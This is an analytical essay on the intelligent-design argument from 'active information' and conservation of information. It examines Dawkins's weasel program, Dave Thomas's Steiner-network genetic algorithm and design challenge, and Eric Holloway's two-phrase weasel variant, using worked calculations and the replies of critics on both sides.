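In the 2010 blog discussion, a reader welcomed the new article because it described extracting information from an oracle instead of smuggling it in. Ewert replied that information was still being smuggled in through the availability of the oracle. This exchange was the background to his question about where nature gets a good oracle.

Another reader asked Ewert how he knew that nature's oracle was good. He answered that it is good because a search can extract a lot of active information from it. On that definition, an oracle is good if the searches that use it succeed, so Ewert was asking why evolution works as well as it does. That's a reasonable question, but expressing the success in bits doesn't help answer it.

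The same reader pointed out that we can take any deterministic natural process, call its outcome the target, and find plenty of active information. As the reader put it, "Non-randomness implies causality, not necessarily sentience." A marble dropped into a bowl, for example, comes to rest at the bottom. If the bottom makes up a thousandth of the bowl's surface, a blind choice of resting place would hit it 1 time in 1,000, while the marble gets there practically every time. The bowl therefore has about 10 bits of active information, though nobody guides the marble.

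Ewert objected that this names the target after the outcome is known, whereas the point of a search is that we don't know the target beforehand. He is right that we need a rule against naming targets afterwards, or every event would count as a success. But the rule also creates a problem for his own side, since biologists know about birds and proteins only because evolution has already produced them. His suggestion that evolution always targets something better than the current form avoids this problem, but leaves no fixed target whose improbability we could calculate.

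Dembski's answer is that life presupposes certain functions, a point he repeated in a 2026 podcast interview, ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*. He added that we can call these functions targets without assuming that anyone aims at them. His answer works better for the genetic code than for birds, since life existed without birds for most of its history. And if no one has to aim at a target, reaching it is not in itself evidence of a purpose.

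Active information also depends on the choice of baseline. Dembski and Marks treat all candidates as equally likely when they have no other knowledge, following a principle of Jacob Bernoulli's, but they also write that "other baselines can be used". Suppose a factory makes only locks with even digits. If we take the factory's locks as our baseline, knowing that the digits are even adds no active information, although guesses made with that knowledge open the lock exactly as often as before. If Dawkins's monkey had used a typewriter with 50 keys, the weasel phrase would have 158 bits of endogenous information instead of 133.

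The set of possibilities is harder to justify in biology than for a lock or a phrase, where the manufacturer or programmer can at least specify it. In *Conservation of Information Made Simple*, Dembski estimates that no more than 1 in 10⁶⁰ chains of 100 amino acids will fold into a shape that might work as a protein, which is about 199 bits if all chains are equally likely. But organisms inherit genes for chains that already fold, with small changes, rather than assembling their proteins at random. This baseline therefore describes the same process as the haemoglobin number that Dawkins rejected.

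### Which searches the theorem includes

Felsenstein and English do not dispute the later theorem's mathematics. They argue that most of the "searches" it averages over have nothing to do with evolution. Some do not use fitness at all, and others select less fit organisms. For the weasel phrase, the searches would include one that always produces 28 Qs. The theorem also allows any set of candidates to be the target, even the least fit. Felsenstein had earlier thought that the average covered all possible fitness functions, and he corrected himself in their article.

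English had a longer history with the subject than most critics. By Dembski's own account, English used the phrase "conservation of information" for a no-free-lunch result in 1996, long before he and Felsenstein wrote their reply.

To show how unusual evolution is among these searches, they imagine an organism with a stretch of 1,000 DNA bases. Each base can change to three others, so the sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it in one place. In each generation, the organism moves to the fittest neighbour if that is fitter than its present sequence. The target is the fittest sequence of all. After one move, the organism will have reached the target if it started there or at any of the target's 3,000 neighbours, so its chance of success is 3,001 times that of a single blind guess. This advantage amounts to 11.6 bits of active information, however irregular the fitness function is.

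This part of their argument proves less than it seems to. The organism compares 3,001 sequences to make its move. A blind search that tried 3,001 different sequences would have the same chance of finding the target. The 11.6 bits are only the log₂ Q that Dembski and Marks assign to repeated guessing.

English also simulated the organism on a "white noise" fitness surface, where every sequence has a random fitness unrelated to that of its neighbours. The organism typically got stuck at sequences fitter than 99.98 per cent of all others. The best of 5,000 random guesses would do about as well, and the organism examines thousands of sequences along the way. The no-free-lunch theorem applies exactly to such a surface, so selection can have no advantage there over blind guessing with the same number of tries.

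The large gains come from smoothness. On the smoothest kind of surface, Felsenstein and English calculate that the organism can reach the target within 49 moves from about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points. This gives the search 356 bits of active information, nearly three times the information in the entire weasel phrase. Even so, there are about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences, so the search would still have only about a 1 in 10⁴⁹⁵ chance of succeeding from a random start. On a surface like the weasel program's, the organism would need about 750 moves from a typical start, because about three quarters of the bases would be wrong.

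They also doubt that evolution should count as a search. A species can do well without reaching the fittest possible sequence, because its survival depends on how fit it is at each stage.

### Physics and smooth fitness surfaces

Felsenstein attributes the weak interaction between most genes to ordinary physics. When he moves a pebble in his back yard, the grass, trees and fences don't rearrange themselves, because most objects affect each other only weakly at a distance. He expects such weak interactions to make fitness surfaces fairly smooth.

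Ewert replied that Felsenstein and English had found nothing wrong with the theorems. Felsenstein (2015), in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*, agreed and said that the dispute was about what the theorems imply. Ewert had argued that evolution needs a suitable fitness landscape as well as selection, replication and mutation, and that this landscape has to come from something beyond Darwinism, such as "laws or self-organization". Felsenstein answered that the laws could simply be those of physics, and the self-organization could be reproduction.

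The two men agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that selection needs a helpful fitness landscape and that it does not by itself explain why such a landscape exists. They disagree about whether ordinary physics is enough to explain it.

Felsenstein's argument gives a good reason to expect fitness surfaces smoother than white noise, which is a very low standard. The weasel program's surface is exceptionally smooth because each letter contributes to the score separately. Jeavons calls such functions separable and points out that the vast majority of fitness functions are not. He imagines scoring a whole sentence by how plausible it would be as a remark by Hamlet about clouds and weasels, and asks what small change would improve YONDER CLOUD ALMOST IN CAMEL. Similarly, almost any change to a working lock or its key makes the pair work less well unless the other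 changes too.

Evolution can also be slow without getting stuck. Jeavons cites work by Artem Kaznatcheev on landscapes where every step along a path is an improvement, but reaching the nearest peak can take exponentially many steps. No one knows how common such landscapes are in nature.

Jeavons also concedes much to Dembski's side about computer programs. In his experience, evolutionary algorithms rarely work well without a lot of adjustment. The programmer has to choose the size and variety of the starting population, the rule for selecting parents, the mutation rate and how to combine the parents' features. Often no fixed settings are good enough, and the program has to change them as it runs.

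This is better evidence about engineering than about nature. An engineer has a particular problem to solve by a deadline and counts anything else as failure, whereas a lineage that makes no progress towards eyes may still survive. Jeavons acknowledges several such differences, including that biological fitness is not a function anyone fixed in advance. He also says that measured biological landscapes often seem to have many local peaks. This bears on Felsenstein's argument, because parts of a single protein can interact strongly even if long-range forces are weak.

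Jeavons does not conclude that evolution failed to happen. He thinks that if biological landscapes turn out to be unusually favourable, this would be a remarkable case of fine-tuning and "highly compatible with the idea of overall design". But a result that is compatible with design is evidence for it only if the result is more likely with a designer than without one, and active information does not measure that.

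### Dembski's law of conservation of information

Dembski has since turned the argument into a proposed law of nature. He published a 58-page monograph on it in the journal *BIO-Complexity* in 2025 and summarised it on his Substack. The summary, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, compares his law to the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. His law would likewise rule out search processes that create information rather than redistribute what already exists. Mind Matters (2025) reported his view that finding the right instructions for a search is at least as hard as the search itself. By April 2026 the claim had become more ambitious. The subtitle of *The Universe Doesn’t Do Charity* (Dembski, 2026) states that conservation of information destroys the credibility of Darwinian naturalism.

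Dembski was milder about the weasel program in the podcast interview, which was for a series that the Discovery Institute produces. He said that all the information was built into the program, but that he didn't know whether Dawkins would claim to have created any from scratch. He mainly criticized *Climbing Mount Improbable*, in which Dawkins compares evolution to reaching a summit by a gentle path up the back of a mountain. Dembski replied that a mountain with such a path is itself improbable.

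He supported this with an inequality. Let E be an improbable event and A something that makes it more likely, which he calls a probability amplifier. Then

P(E) ≥ P(E given A) × P(A)

If E is very improbable but almost certain given A, then A must be very improbable too. The inequality is always true, because the right-hand side is the chance that A and E both happen, which cannot exceed the chance that E happens. Rearranging it gives the same limit of p/q as the search for a search.

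The inequality holds only if P(E) is the chance of the event by every possible route, including the route through A, but Dembski needs it to be the chance by blind guessing. For example, sodium and chlorine ions placed at random would almost never form a regular lattice, yet they do so reliably when salt water dries. If we used the random figure for P(E), we would have to conclude that salt water almost never dries. It dries all the time, so the true probability of a crystal must be much higher than the random figure.

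Dembski can answer that the laws that make salt crystallise are themselves special. Felsenstein and English say that this is an argument to have with cosmologists. We can count the combinations of a lock, but we can't calculate how improbable these laws are, because nobody knows what range of physical laws was possible or how likely each was.

The monograph soon drew criticism on the forum Peaceful Science. In the November 2025 thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, Roy rejected its opening claim that programmers must always supply the information that evolutionary algorithms output. Another contributor mentioned programs that look for the shortest network connecting a set of points. Dembski's colleagues had found signs that programmers had tuned one of these programs, but the tuning was the same for every set of points, so it could not have contained the answer to each.

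The same contributor complained that Dembski had misrepresented the argument from physics by saying its author believed all fitness surfaces are smooth. The author's actual claim was that many are much smoother than white noise. Rough surfaces are easy to find, but they refute only the claim that all surfaces are smooth.

Commenters in the thread also discussed one of the monograph's examples, in which words evolve from the letter A through other English words. Dembski reported that a computer search using a standard word list found no route to HYMN, ENVY, TOFU, OBEY or IDOL. A reader soon supplied some routes, such as A, I, ID, IDO, IDOL, by allowing words that were missing from the list. Dembski's result may well be correct for his list, but the exchange shows that a claim that evolution cannot reach something depends heavily on knowing which intermediates work, and nobody has a complete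 list of functional proteins.

A contributor to *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, on the same forum, was less careful and dismissed the principle as something Dembski invented and people outside intelligent design ignore. Dembski's version may be his own, but the biologist Peter Medawar wrote about a law of conservation of information in 1984.

### From information to intelligence

Even if every successful search gets its information from an earlier source, that source need not be intelligent. Dembski partly conceded this in 2012 when discussing bacteria that evolved the ability to digest nylon, a material that did not exist before the 1930s. He wrote that the bacteria gained new information from their environment, and that such environments presumably need no intelligent guidance.

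His argument therefore depends on following the information further back. In a statement from his laboratory's website, which Felsenstein quotes, Marks describes a series of sources in which each evolutionary process gets its information from another. He says that no step has to violate ordinary physical causality, but that the series as a whole points to an intelligent designer as its ultimate source. Felsenstein thinks the argument could at most support theistic evolution, in which a designer arranges the laws of nature and leaves natural selection to do the rest.

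Even that needs a further premise. If the environment needs an explanation because it makes life more probable, then so does a designer who makes life more probable. If we put the designer in place of A in Dembski's inequality, the same reasoning makes the designer at least as improbable as the mountain. Dembski avoids this by giving intelligence a special status. In ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence*, the last part of the 2026 interview, he says creating information is what intelligences do.

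That may be a defensible view of minds, but it does not follow from the mathematics. The formula for active information shows only a higher value of q, whether the cause is a programmer who stores a phrase or a bowl that guides a marble.

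## Fitness functions that test solutions without storing one

Active information does not show why a search succeeds, so we have to look at the fitness function to find out whether a programmer has put the answer into a program. Some fitness functions contain a stored answer, a copy of the solution, as in the weasel program. Others are tests, which measure some property of a candidate without holding a copy of a solution. The spider-web programs, for example, count flies.

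One way to tell whether a fitness function stores a solution is to ask whether someone with no idea of the solution could have written it. Anyone could write a function that counts flies, but writing the weasel program's function required knowing the phrase.

### Borderline cases

A checksum is a number calculated from a longer piece of text, often used to detect copying errors. If A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on, with 0 for a space, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL adds up to 259. A program that rewarded totals close to 259 would easily find a string with that total. But more than 10³⁶ strings, about 1 in 2,700, have the same total, so the program would almost certainly stop at the wrong one.

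Websites often store a much longer kind of checksum in place of a password. A checksum of this kind would match the weasel phrase and, in practice, no other string of 28 characters. The programmer needs the phrase to calculate the checksum, so a program that stores the checksum indirectly stores the answer. The checksum would not help the program, though, because changing one letter changes all of it, so partial matches would earn no credit.

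Lists of input-output examples are harder to classify. Avida, one of the simulations Witt criticised, rewards small computer programs that compute a logical function called EQU, which is true when its two inputs match. The inputs have only four possible combinations, so a complete list of correct outputs has four lines. Dembski and Marks label EQU "the target" in *Evolutionary Informatics*, a set of slides from 2009. The programmers chose EQU, but the four lines don't show which instructions will compute it, or in what order.

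Whether such a list stores the answer depends on what we are looking for. In *Target?*, Thomas (2006) mentions a program that breeds other programs until one prints "Hello World". It first scores the printed words for correctness, and once they are right it also rewards shorter programs. The fitness function stores the words "Hello World" but not a short program that prints them. This distinction disappears if a candidate can be a table of the listed outputs, because then a copy of the list is a solution.

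A fitness function that measures a candidate's distance from a known optimum has to store that optimum, so it contains the answer. The weasel program scores candidates this way. Biologists also use models in which an animal's fitness falls as its traits move away from an ideal set. These models can show how a population approaches an optimum, but they take the optimum as given.

Storing only the best possible score is different from storing the solution. If we know that the shortest road network between some towns is 1,212 miles long, we can score networks by how far they exceed 1,212 miles. This ranks them in the same order as their lengths do, and the number doesn't show where the roads should go.

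### The shortest network between fixed points

*Target?* is by Dave Thomas, a physicist and mathematician who heads a sceptics' group in New Mexico. In 2001 he wrote a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds coded solutions to a problem, to find out whether such programs could succeed without a stored target. He chose Steiner's problem, which is to find the shortest network of straight lines that connects a given set of points. The lines may also meet at extra junctions anywhere between the points.

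Take four towns at the corners of a square whose sides are one unit long. Roads along three sides connect them with a total length of 3. Two diagonal roads that meet in the middle are shorter, at 2√2, or about 2.83. A network with two junctions can be shorter still. Put the junctions on the horizontal line through the centre, one at a distance x from the left side and the other at the same distance from the right. Then join each junction to the two nearest corners and to the other junction. The total length is

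4√(x² + 1/4) + 1 − 2x

| Distance x | Shape | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An H | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | | 2.84 |
| 0.2 | | 2.75 |
| 0.289 | Roads meet at 120 degrees | 2.73 |
| 0.4 | | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | An X, with both junctions at the centre | 2.83 |

The length is smallest when x is 1/√12 (about 0.289), where it equals 1 + √3 (about 2.73). A program that keeps whichever network is shorter can reach this minimum in small steps from either the H or the X. Its fitness function only has to add up lengths, and does not score junctions or the angles at which roads meet.

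Soap films can solve the same problem. Thomas joined two clear plates with a post for each town, dipped them in soapy water and drew them out. Surface tension shrinks the film, which settles into walls that meet at 120 degrees. Like his program, the film sometimes settles into a network that isn't the shortest one.

### How Thomas's program codes and scores a network

Thomas's original problem had five points. The program writes each candidate network as a string of 62 characters, in three parts.

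- The first two digits give the number of junctions in use, from 00 to 04.
- The next 24 digits give the positions of four possible junctions, with three digits for each coordinate.
- The last 36 characters are each T or F, one for every pair among the nine points, and show whether a road joins that pair.

If a candidate uses only two junctions, the digits for the other two have no effect, but they can still mutate and come back into use later. Thomas counted about 7 × 10³⁴ possible combinations of positions and roads.

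The fitness function adds up the lengths of all the roads in use, and lower scores are better. If any of the five points is unconnected, the candidate scores 100,000, which is far more than the total length of any sensible network.

The program starts with about 2,000 random strings and breeds them for a few hundred generations. Shorter networks are more likely to become parents. Two parents swap everything after a randomly chosen place in their strings, so each offspring has the beginning of one and the end of the other. Mutation replaces a digit, or changes a T to an F or an F to a T. Some of the best candidates survive unchanged.

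In each run, the population settled on one compact network within 100 to 200 generations, but the network varied between runs. Over hundreds of runs, Thomas found about a dozen shapes. The most common appeared in 62 per cent of runs, and one without any junctions appeared in 26 per cent. The shortest possible network, with three junctions and a length of 1,212 units, appeared in only about 1 run in 200, while one with two junctions and a length of 1,217 units appeared in 9 per cent. Thomas explained that a difference of five units gives the shorter network only a slight selective advantage, and that the simpler shape is easier to reach. He called the good but imperfect networks "MacGyvers", after a television hero who improvises his way out of trouble.

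### Giving the same program a stored answer

Thomas later added a switch that replaced his test with a stored answer, so that the program scored candidates by how many characters differed from one particular string (Thomas 2006, *Genetic Algorithms for Uncommonly Dense Software Engineers*). He deliberately chose the string for a network 2,874 units long, more than twice the shortest possible length. Every run moved toward that string. Of the two runs he printed, one matched it exactly and the other differed by one character.

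This is a better comparison than comparing the Steiner program with the weasel program, because the coding, mutation and breeding stay the same and only the fitness function changes. When the fitness function compares candidates with a stored network, the program finds that network, however bad it is. When the fitness function scores length instead, the program finds several different short networks and usually misses the shortest one.

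The code published in *Steiner Genetic Algorithm* (Thomas, 2006) contains the full solution to the five-point problem, but it is in a comment, which the computer ignores, next to the clumsy network that the switch activates. So finding the answer in the code is not enough to show that the program uses it.

Thomas also planted a finished network in the first generation. It was 1,403 units long, and he had seen it in soap films but never in his runs. It beat most of its random rivals at first, but shorter networks wiped it out after about a dozen generations. Planting it gave it no advantage, because fitness still depended only on length.

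### The August 2006 challenge

In July 2006 Thomas published his results on The Panda's Thumb, linked to the full code, and asked critics to point to the part that contained the answer. One critic, Salvador Cordova, wrote for Dembski's blog, Uncommon Descent, and later made the argument about moving targets under the name scordova. He compared Thomas to someone who shoots a man with a paintball gun and then says he was aiming only at the man's shirt. The shirt stands for the request for a short network, and the man stands for the shortest network.

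On 14 August, in *Take the Design Challenge!*, Thomas (2006) replied that if the fitness function was so close to the solution, his critics should have no trouble finding the solution. He gave them six points, in two rows of three, and a week to send in the shortest network connecting the points. Anyone could enter, but he particularly wanted answers from people who said that the fitness function already contained the solution.

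Thomas had picked the six points a few days earlier, expecting the best network to be a "double bow-tie", in which the four-town solution appears twice, side by side. But in an overnight batch of 300 runs, the program found a shorter network in run 150 and its mirror image in run 162. In both, the bow-ties are slightly twisted and joined in the middle.

Thomas (2006), in *Design Challenge Results*, announced the outcome on 21 August.

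| Network | Length | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 1,586.5 | Eight people, Thomas's program and a genetic algorithm by Julian Onions |
| Same layout with two roads left horizontal | about 1,591 | Kari Tikkanen |
| Best "MacGyver" | 1,596.3 | Cordova and five others |
| Double bow-tie | 1,839.2 | Thomas's first guess and Cordova's first serious attempt |

Five more people, including Elsberry, described the right shape without working out its exact measurements. In 2010 Thomas said that 15 humans had found the correct solution, a count that seems to include people who had only the shape or came very close. He said none of them supported intelligent design.

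Cordova posted the double bow-tie on 15 August and a rough version of his final answer that night. Four days later he had worked out the measurements, and his network was only 0.6 per cent too long. According to Thomas, he used trigonometry and web pages about Steiner networks, and did not try to extract the answer from the code.

The contest proves less than Thomas claimed. Cordova may have failed only because he was not very good at geometry, and if he had succeeded, it would not have shown that the program stored the solution. Eight people did succeed, using only the six points and the instruction to make the network short. Those two things determine the solution, but someone still has to find it. Thomas's switch is better evidence that the program does not store the solution.

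Cordova also answered with a program of his own, which bred its way to the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. He called it "computational theatrics" like Thomas's, and pointed out that nobody would find the answer, 500500, by searching the code. Thomas (2006), in *Calling ID's Bluff, Calling ID's Bluff*, worked out how it did this. For each whole number i from 1 to 500, the program keeps a value y, random at first, and accepts a change to y only if it reduces

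(i − y)² + (i + 500 − y)²

This is smallest when y is i + 250, halfway between i and i + 500. The values therefore move towards 251, 252, 253 and so on up to 750. The program adds them up and doubles the total to get 500,500.

Cordova's fitness function effectively stores the answer. It doesn't involve adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000. It pulls each value towards a number that a simple formula fixes in advance, and the program works only because those 500 numbers happen to add up to half the right total. Thomas said that the program was the weasel program again because it looks for only one answer, but that isn't quite the right objection. A program that scores numbers by how close their square is to 2 has only one positive solution, and a programmer can write it without knowing that solution.

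After the results, Cordova said that the program had won because computers calculate faster than people. Thomas replied by having his computer generate random networks for 14 hours at 8,000 a second. The best of more than 400 million was 2,502 units long, while the worst of his 300 breeding runs, each of which produced only about 2 million candidates, had ended at 1,877. The random search gave every possible road an even chance of being present, so most of its networks had far more roads than they needed. A random search that avoided spare roads would have done better, but speed alone doesn't explain the program's success.

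### What the programmer still supplies

The most careful objection to Thomas's program, which does not depend on finding a hidden copy of the answer, came from John Bracht, a student who heard Thomas lecture in 2001 and later worked with Dembski. Bracht pointed out that the solution has to connect all the points and do so by the shortest path, and that the program selects for exactly those two properties. The programmer had also chosen a code that could describe only networks. Bracht thought we could identify such choices in any evolutionary program and show that an intelligent person had made them.

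Ewert, Dembski and Marks developed this objection in a 2012 article, *Climbing the Steiner Tree*. Uncommon Descent's *Memo to physicist David Thomas* (2012) printed the abstract, which says that Thomas supplied information by restricting the possible solutions, strengthening selection and arranging the code so that mixing two parents would often help. The article also answered his request for a specific piece of code by picking out the lines in his original Fortran program that give every starting network at least two junctions. A commenter on the blog added that a programmer could supply the answer as a procedure, without supplying the actual shape.

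They are right that these choices matter. In the square example, the shortest network without junctions is 3 units long, one junction reduces this to 2.83 and two reduce it to 2.73. For Thomas's five points, the shortest network without junctions is 1,246 units long, and the shortest of all is 1,212. If he had not allowed for junctions in the code, the program could not have found the shortest network. But allowing them doesn't determine where they should go, which roads should meet there or how many the best network needs. In 26 per cent of Thomas's original runs, the final network had no junctions.

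Other critics told Thomas that his random starting networks already contained the answers, and that the program only had to remove the spare roads. He tested this by removing roads from the 2,874-unit network himself. His two attempts reached 1,473 and 1,368 units, still 21 and 13 per cent too long. Two attempts at one network can't rule out the idea, but they illustrate a problem with it, since removing roads doesn't move the junctions.

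In *War of the Weasels*, Thomas (2010) responded to the claim that "shorter is better" is itself the target. He wrote that asking for a vehicle that can take people to the Moon and back does not produce the plans for an Apollo spacecraft. This shows that stating a goal does not supply a design, but his program received more than a goal, because the fitness function graded every network the program tried. An engineer who could immediately learn how well each sketch of a Moon rocket would work would have a great advantage over one who knew only the goal.

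In *Target?*, a 2016 sequel to his original post, Thomas accused the 2012 article of replacing his problem with an easier one. The article had argued that random guessing would soon find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network without extra junctions, so finding it was no great achievement. It also said that two of his MacGyvers were longer than this tree. Thomas pointed out that his best two were shorter, at 1,217 and 1,224 units compared with 1,246. Random guessing may well find the spanning tree, but that would not explain these shorter networks.

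Thomas also said that the Fortran program had started its junctions near the centre, and that he had removed this feature from his faster C++ version because it was unnecessary. He was justified in calling it unnecessary, but the C++ code still starts every network with all its junctions in use, so the narrower complaint about favourable starting conditions applies to it too.

He then took the six points from a drawing that his critics had labelled a Steiner tree and ran his program on them. It found a network 132 units shorter than the one drawn. This is good evidence that the program had no stored answer, because the points came from his critics and the program used the same rule of adding up lengths.

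Returning to the six-point problem in *ID Movement Still Stymied By Genetic Algorithms*, Thomas (2020) wrote that he had expected the double bow-tie, so he could not have smuggled in a different solution that he did not know. His sceptics' group, NMSR, likewise argues that if a program can surprise its author, the author cannot have fed it the answer.

The surprise is less impressive than it sounds. Each half of the double bow-tie already connects the two middle points, so the whole network connects them twice, and removing a road from the loop would shorten the network. Thomas admitted that he had not given the matter much thought, but his argument still works, since he could hardly have copied in a shape he had not thought of. It doesn't answer Bracht, though, because a programmer can choose a helpful code and a helpful score without knowing what they will produce.

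### Antennas that evolved in simulation

Engineers use tests of this kind for problems with no obvious solution. In a passage Thomas quotes from *No Free Lunch*, Dembski discussed one example. Edward Altshuler and Derek Linden wanted a wire antenna that radiated equally well in every direction over a hemisphere above a flat surface. No neat, symmetrical wire does this. In their evolutionary program, the best designs were crooked tangles, although most crooked tangles don't work either.

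Dembski called this "remarkable", but argued that the fitness function "readily supplies" the information in the antenna, since it specifies exactly what counts as good performance. Thomas replied that a pile of wire and a request for an even signal do not amount to a design. In their 2009 slides, Dembski and Marks show another antenna that NASA designed by evolutionary search. They say that the engineer in such work decides which features of the design can vary, chooses how to measure its performance and then searches the possibilities.

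This fairly describes what people contribute, which does not include the antenna's shape. In their 2010 article on oracles, Dembski, Marks and their colleagues also treated antenna simulations as oracles, but, as The Panda's Thumb noted, they analysed only oracles that count matching letters. An antenna simulation calculates how a given wire would radiate and has no stored design to match. An engineer can do this calculation for any wire without knowing which is best.

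A test can determine which candidates count as good without describing them, so the claim that the programmer copied in the answer is wrong for these antennas and for Thomas's networks. The fitness function does guide the search, and Thomas's experiments support this. When he rewarded longer networks, or ignored length, the program no longer produced short ones.

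## When the best-scoring strings are not the intended ones: a program with two targets

Thomas's program found networks that nobody had stored in it, but a program can also store two complete answers and produce neither. Eric Holloway, a computer engineer who writes for the Discovery Institute's website, described such a program in his 2022 Mind Matters article *Dawkins’ Dubious Double Weasel and the Combinatorial Cataclysm* and concluded that natural selection "prevents evolution from happening".

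Holloway starts from the observation that there is usually more than one good way to do something. People fasten shoes with laces or velcro, and birds, bats and insects all fly with very different wings. Hamlet could also have described his cloud in other words, so Holloway gave the weasel program a second phrase of the same length:

```
METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL
IT LOOKS LIKE A WEASEL TO ME
```

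His program changes one character at a time and gives a point for every character that matches either phrase in the same place. One run ended with this:

```
IT HOOKS IT E A WKESEL EASEL
```

Holloway compared selection to a bus that comes to a fork in the road, takes neither branch and crashes. He argued that selection mixes the two phrases together because it works on one character at a time, without information about the goal. Since most problems in nature also have many solutions, he thought selection should mix those together too.

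### How many strings get full marks

Holloway's string scores 28 out of 28, although it looks like a failure. Its first three characters match the second phrase, the H matches the first, the two Os match the second, and every later character matches at least one of them. The string matches IT LOOKS LIKE A WEASEL TO ME in 17 positions and METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL in 14. Both counts include the three positions where the phrases have the same character.

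Those three are the K, the S and the space in places 7 to 9. At each of the other 25 places, the phrases have different characters and either one earns the point. The number of strings with full marks is therefore

2²⁵ = 33,554,432

and only two of them are the phrases Holloway named. (Felsenstein's reply on The Panda's Thumb gives both 2²⁵ and 2²⁶, because he first overlooked the shared space and did not correct every figure.)

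A run that starts from a random string is equally likely to end at any of these 33.5 million strings. At each of the 25 places, the program treats the two acceptable characters alike, so it doesn't tend to take its characters from the same phrase. It ends at one of the two named phrases about once in 17 million runs.

Holloway was right that his program would almost never produce either phrase, but he miscalculated the probability. He multiplied 2⁻²⁵ by 2/27, the chance that a randomly drawn character matches one of the phrases. That chance affects how long the program takes to fill a place, not which phrase the character comes from. Since either phrase would do, the first of the 25 characters can come from either, and only the other 24 must come from the same phrase as the first. Roy, a commenter on the Peaceful Science forum, gave the correct figure, (1/2)²⁴, in *Misunderstanding weasel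 programming*.

Roy also suspected that Holloway had never run the program, partly because the printed string did not look random enough. Characters from the same phrase do tend to come in blocks. Across the 25 places where the phrases differ, the string switches between them 7 times, while a random mixture would switch 12 times on average. But about 3 per cent of random mixtures would switch 7 times or fewer, so this is weak evidence.

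The two-phrase program reaches its maximum score faster than the original does. If every character is wrong at the start, the one-child program needs 2,859 tries on average to find a single phrase. With Holloway's rule, it reaches the maximum score in about 1,730, because most positions have two acceptable characters instead of one.

Holloway says the original program needs 40 queries on average, far too few for the procedure he describes. He seems to have confused generations with candidates. Dawkins's first and third runs took 43 and 41 generations, but each generation contained many offspring, and the program had to score all of them. A reader of Dembski's blog had posted the correct formula for the one-child program in 2010. Even the latched search that Dembski and Marks once attributed to Dawkins has a median of 98 queries, according to *Weasel Ware*, a page from their own laboratory.

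Holloway also considered whether a longer run would eventually find one of the phrases, and decided that it would bring back the "combinatorial explosion" that Dawkins had avoided. The outcome depends on whether the program accepts a new string that scores the same as the old one, which Holloway did not specify. If the program rejects ties, it stays forever at the first string to get full marks. If it accepts them, the string drifts among the 33.5 million strings with full marks, changing a character from one phrase to the other about once in 29 tries, and reaches one of the two phrases after roughly 500 million tries. At 380 strings a second, that would take about two weeks. Typing at random would need about 6 × 10³⁹ tries to produce either phrase, so even this inefficient search avoids nearly all of the explosion.

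Singling out one of the two phrases takes 132.1 bits of information, while getting a perfect score under Holloway's rule takes only 108.1. The other 24 bits are needed to make the other 24 characters come from the same phrase as the first. The program contains both phrases, but its scoring rule doesn't reward strings for keeping to one of them.

Adding phrases makes the difference larger. A third phrase that differed from the other two at every place would raise the number of strings with full marks to 3²⁵ × 2³, or nearly 7 trillion, of which only three would be the named phrases. With 27 phrases that together put every character in every place, all strings would get full marks and the program would finish with its first random guess. The number of strings with full marks rises steeply because Holloway's rule rewards more and more gibberish. He says that his problem grows exponentially with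 the number of solutions, but the number of strings with full marks grows only as a fixed power of the number of phrases.

### Scoring the whole string against one phrase

Roy replied that Holloway had chosen the wrong scoring rule, and wrote a version that counts a string's matches with each phrase separately and uses only the higher count as the score. Under this rule, only the two phrases themselves can get the maximum score.

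The difference is easier to see with two three-letter words, ELK and PIG.

| Candidate | Matches with ELK | Matches with PIG | Holloway's score | Roy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| PIG | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PLG | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| EIK | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ELQ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| EIQ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Holloway's rule ranks PLG level with ELK and PIG, and above ELQ. It gives full marks to eight strings, six of which are mixtures of the two words. Roy's rule gives full marks only to ELK and PIG, and it ranks PLG level with ELQ because each is one letter away from one of those words.

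With longer phrases, the two rules can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. One of Roy's runs passed through METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASED, which scores 27 under either rule. Holloway's mixture scores 28 under his own rule but only 17 under Roy's. Holloway had noticed that his program could pick a less coherent phrase over a more coherent one, and he blamed selection.

Roy published his code and two runs, each with 100 offspring per generation. One reached METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL in 52 generations and the other reached IT LOOKS LIKE A WEASEL TO ME in 44. He complained that Holloway, unlike Dawkins, lets the parent survive when its offspring is worse, but his code has this option switched on too. With 100 offspring the option makes almost no difference, so it doesn't explain why his runs reached their targets.

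Two runs are not many, but for the one-child program we can show that a second phrase never slows the search under Roy's rule. Suppose the string has k wrong characters compared with the phrase it matches better. The chance of correcting one of them on the next try is k/728, the same as if that phrase were the only one, and the program rejects any change that lowers the higher of the two match counts. The second phrase can only help, by giving the program another way to improve. The benefit is small because one extra correct character at the start saves only about 26 tries out of nearly 3,000.

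The program doesn't get stuck at a mixture either. If we started it from Holloway's final string and switched to Roy's rule, it would have 11 characters to correct and reach one of the phrases within about 2,200 tries on average.

Mathematicians study a similar rule under the name TwoMax. The candidates are strings of zeros and ones, and the score is the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, note that a one-child program finds one of the two best strings in time that grows as n log n, the same rate as with a single target.

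Finding both best strings in one population is harder, because the descendants of one side tend to take over. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt analyse a remedy in which each new string competes only with the most similar string in a random sample of the population. They prove that this method finds both strings if the sample is large enough. Separate lineages also work well, because ten of them will all end at the same string only about 1 time in 512. The article leaves out breeding from two parents, because a child of parents from opposite sides is likely to score badly.

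Roy gave rock pocket mice as a natural example of two solutions that stayed separate. Different populations have evolved different coat colours, and the mice have not ended up with patchwork coats.

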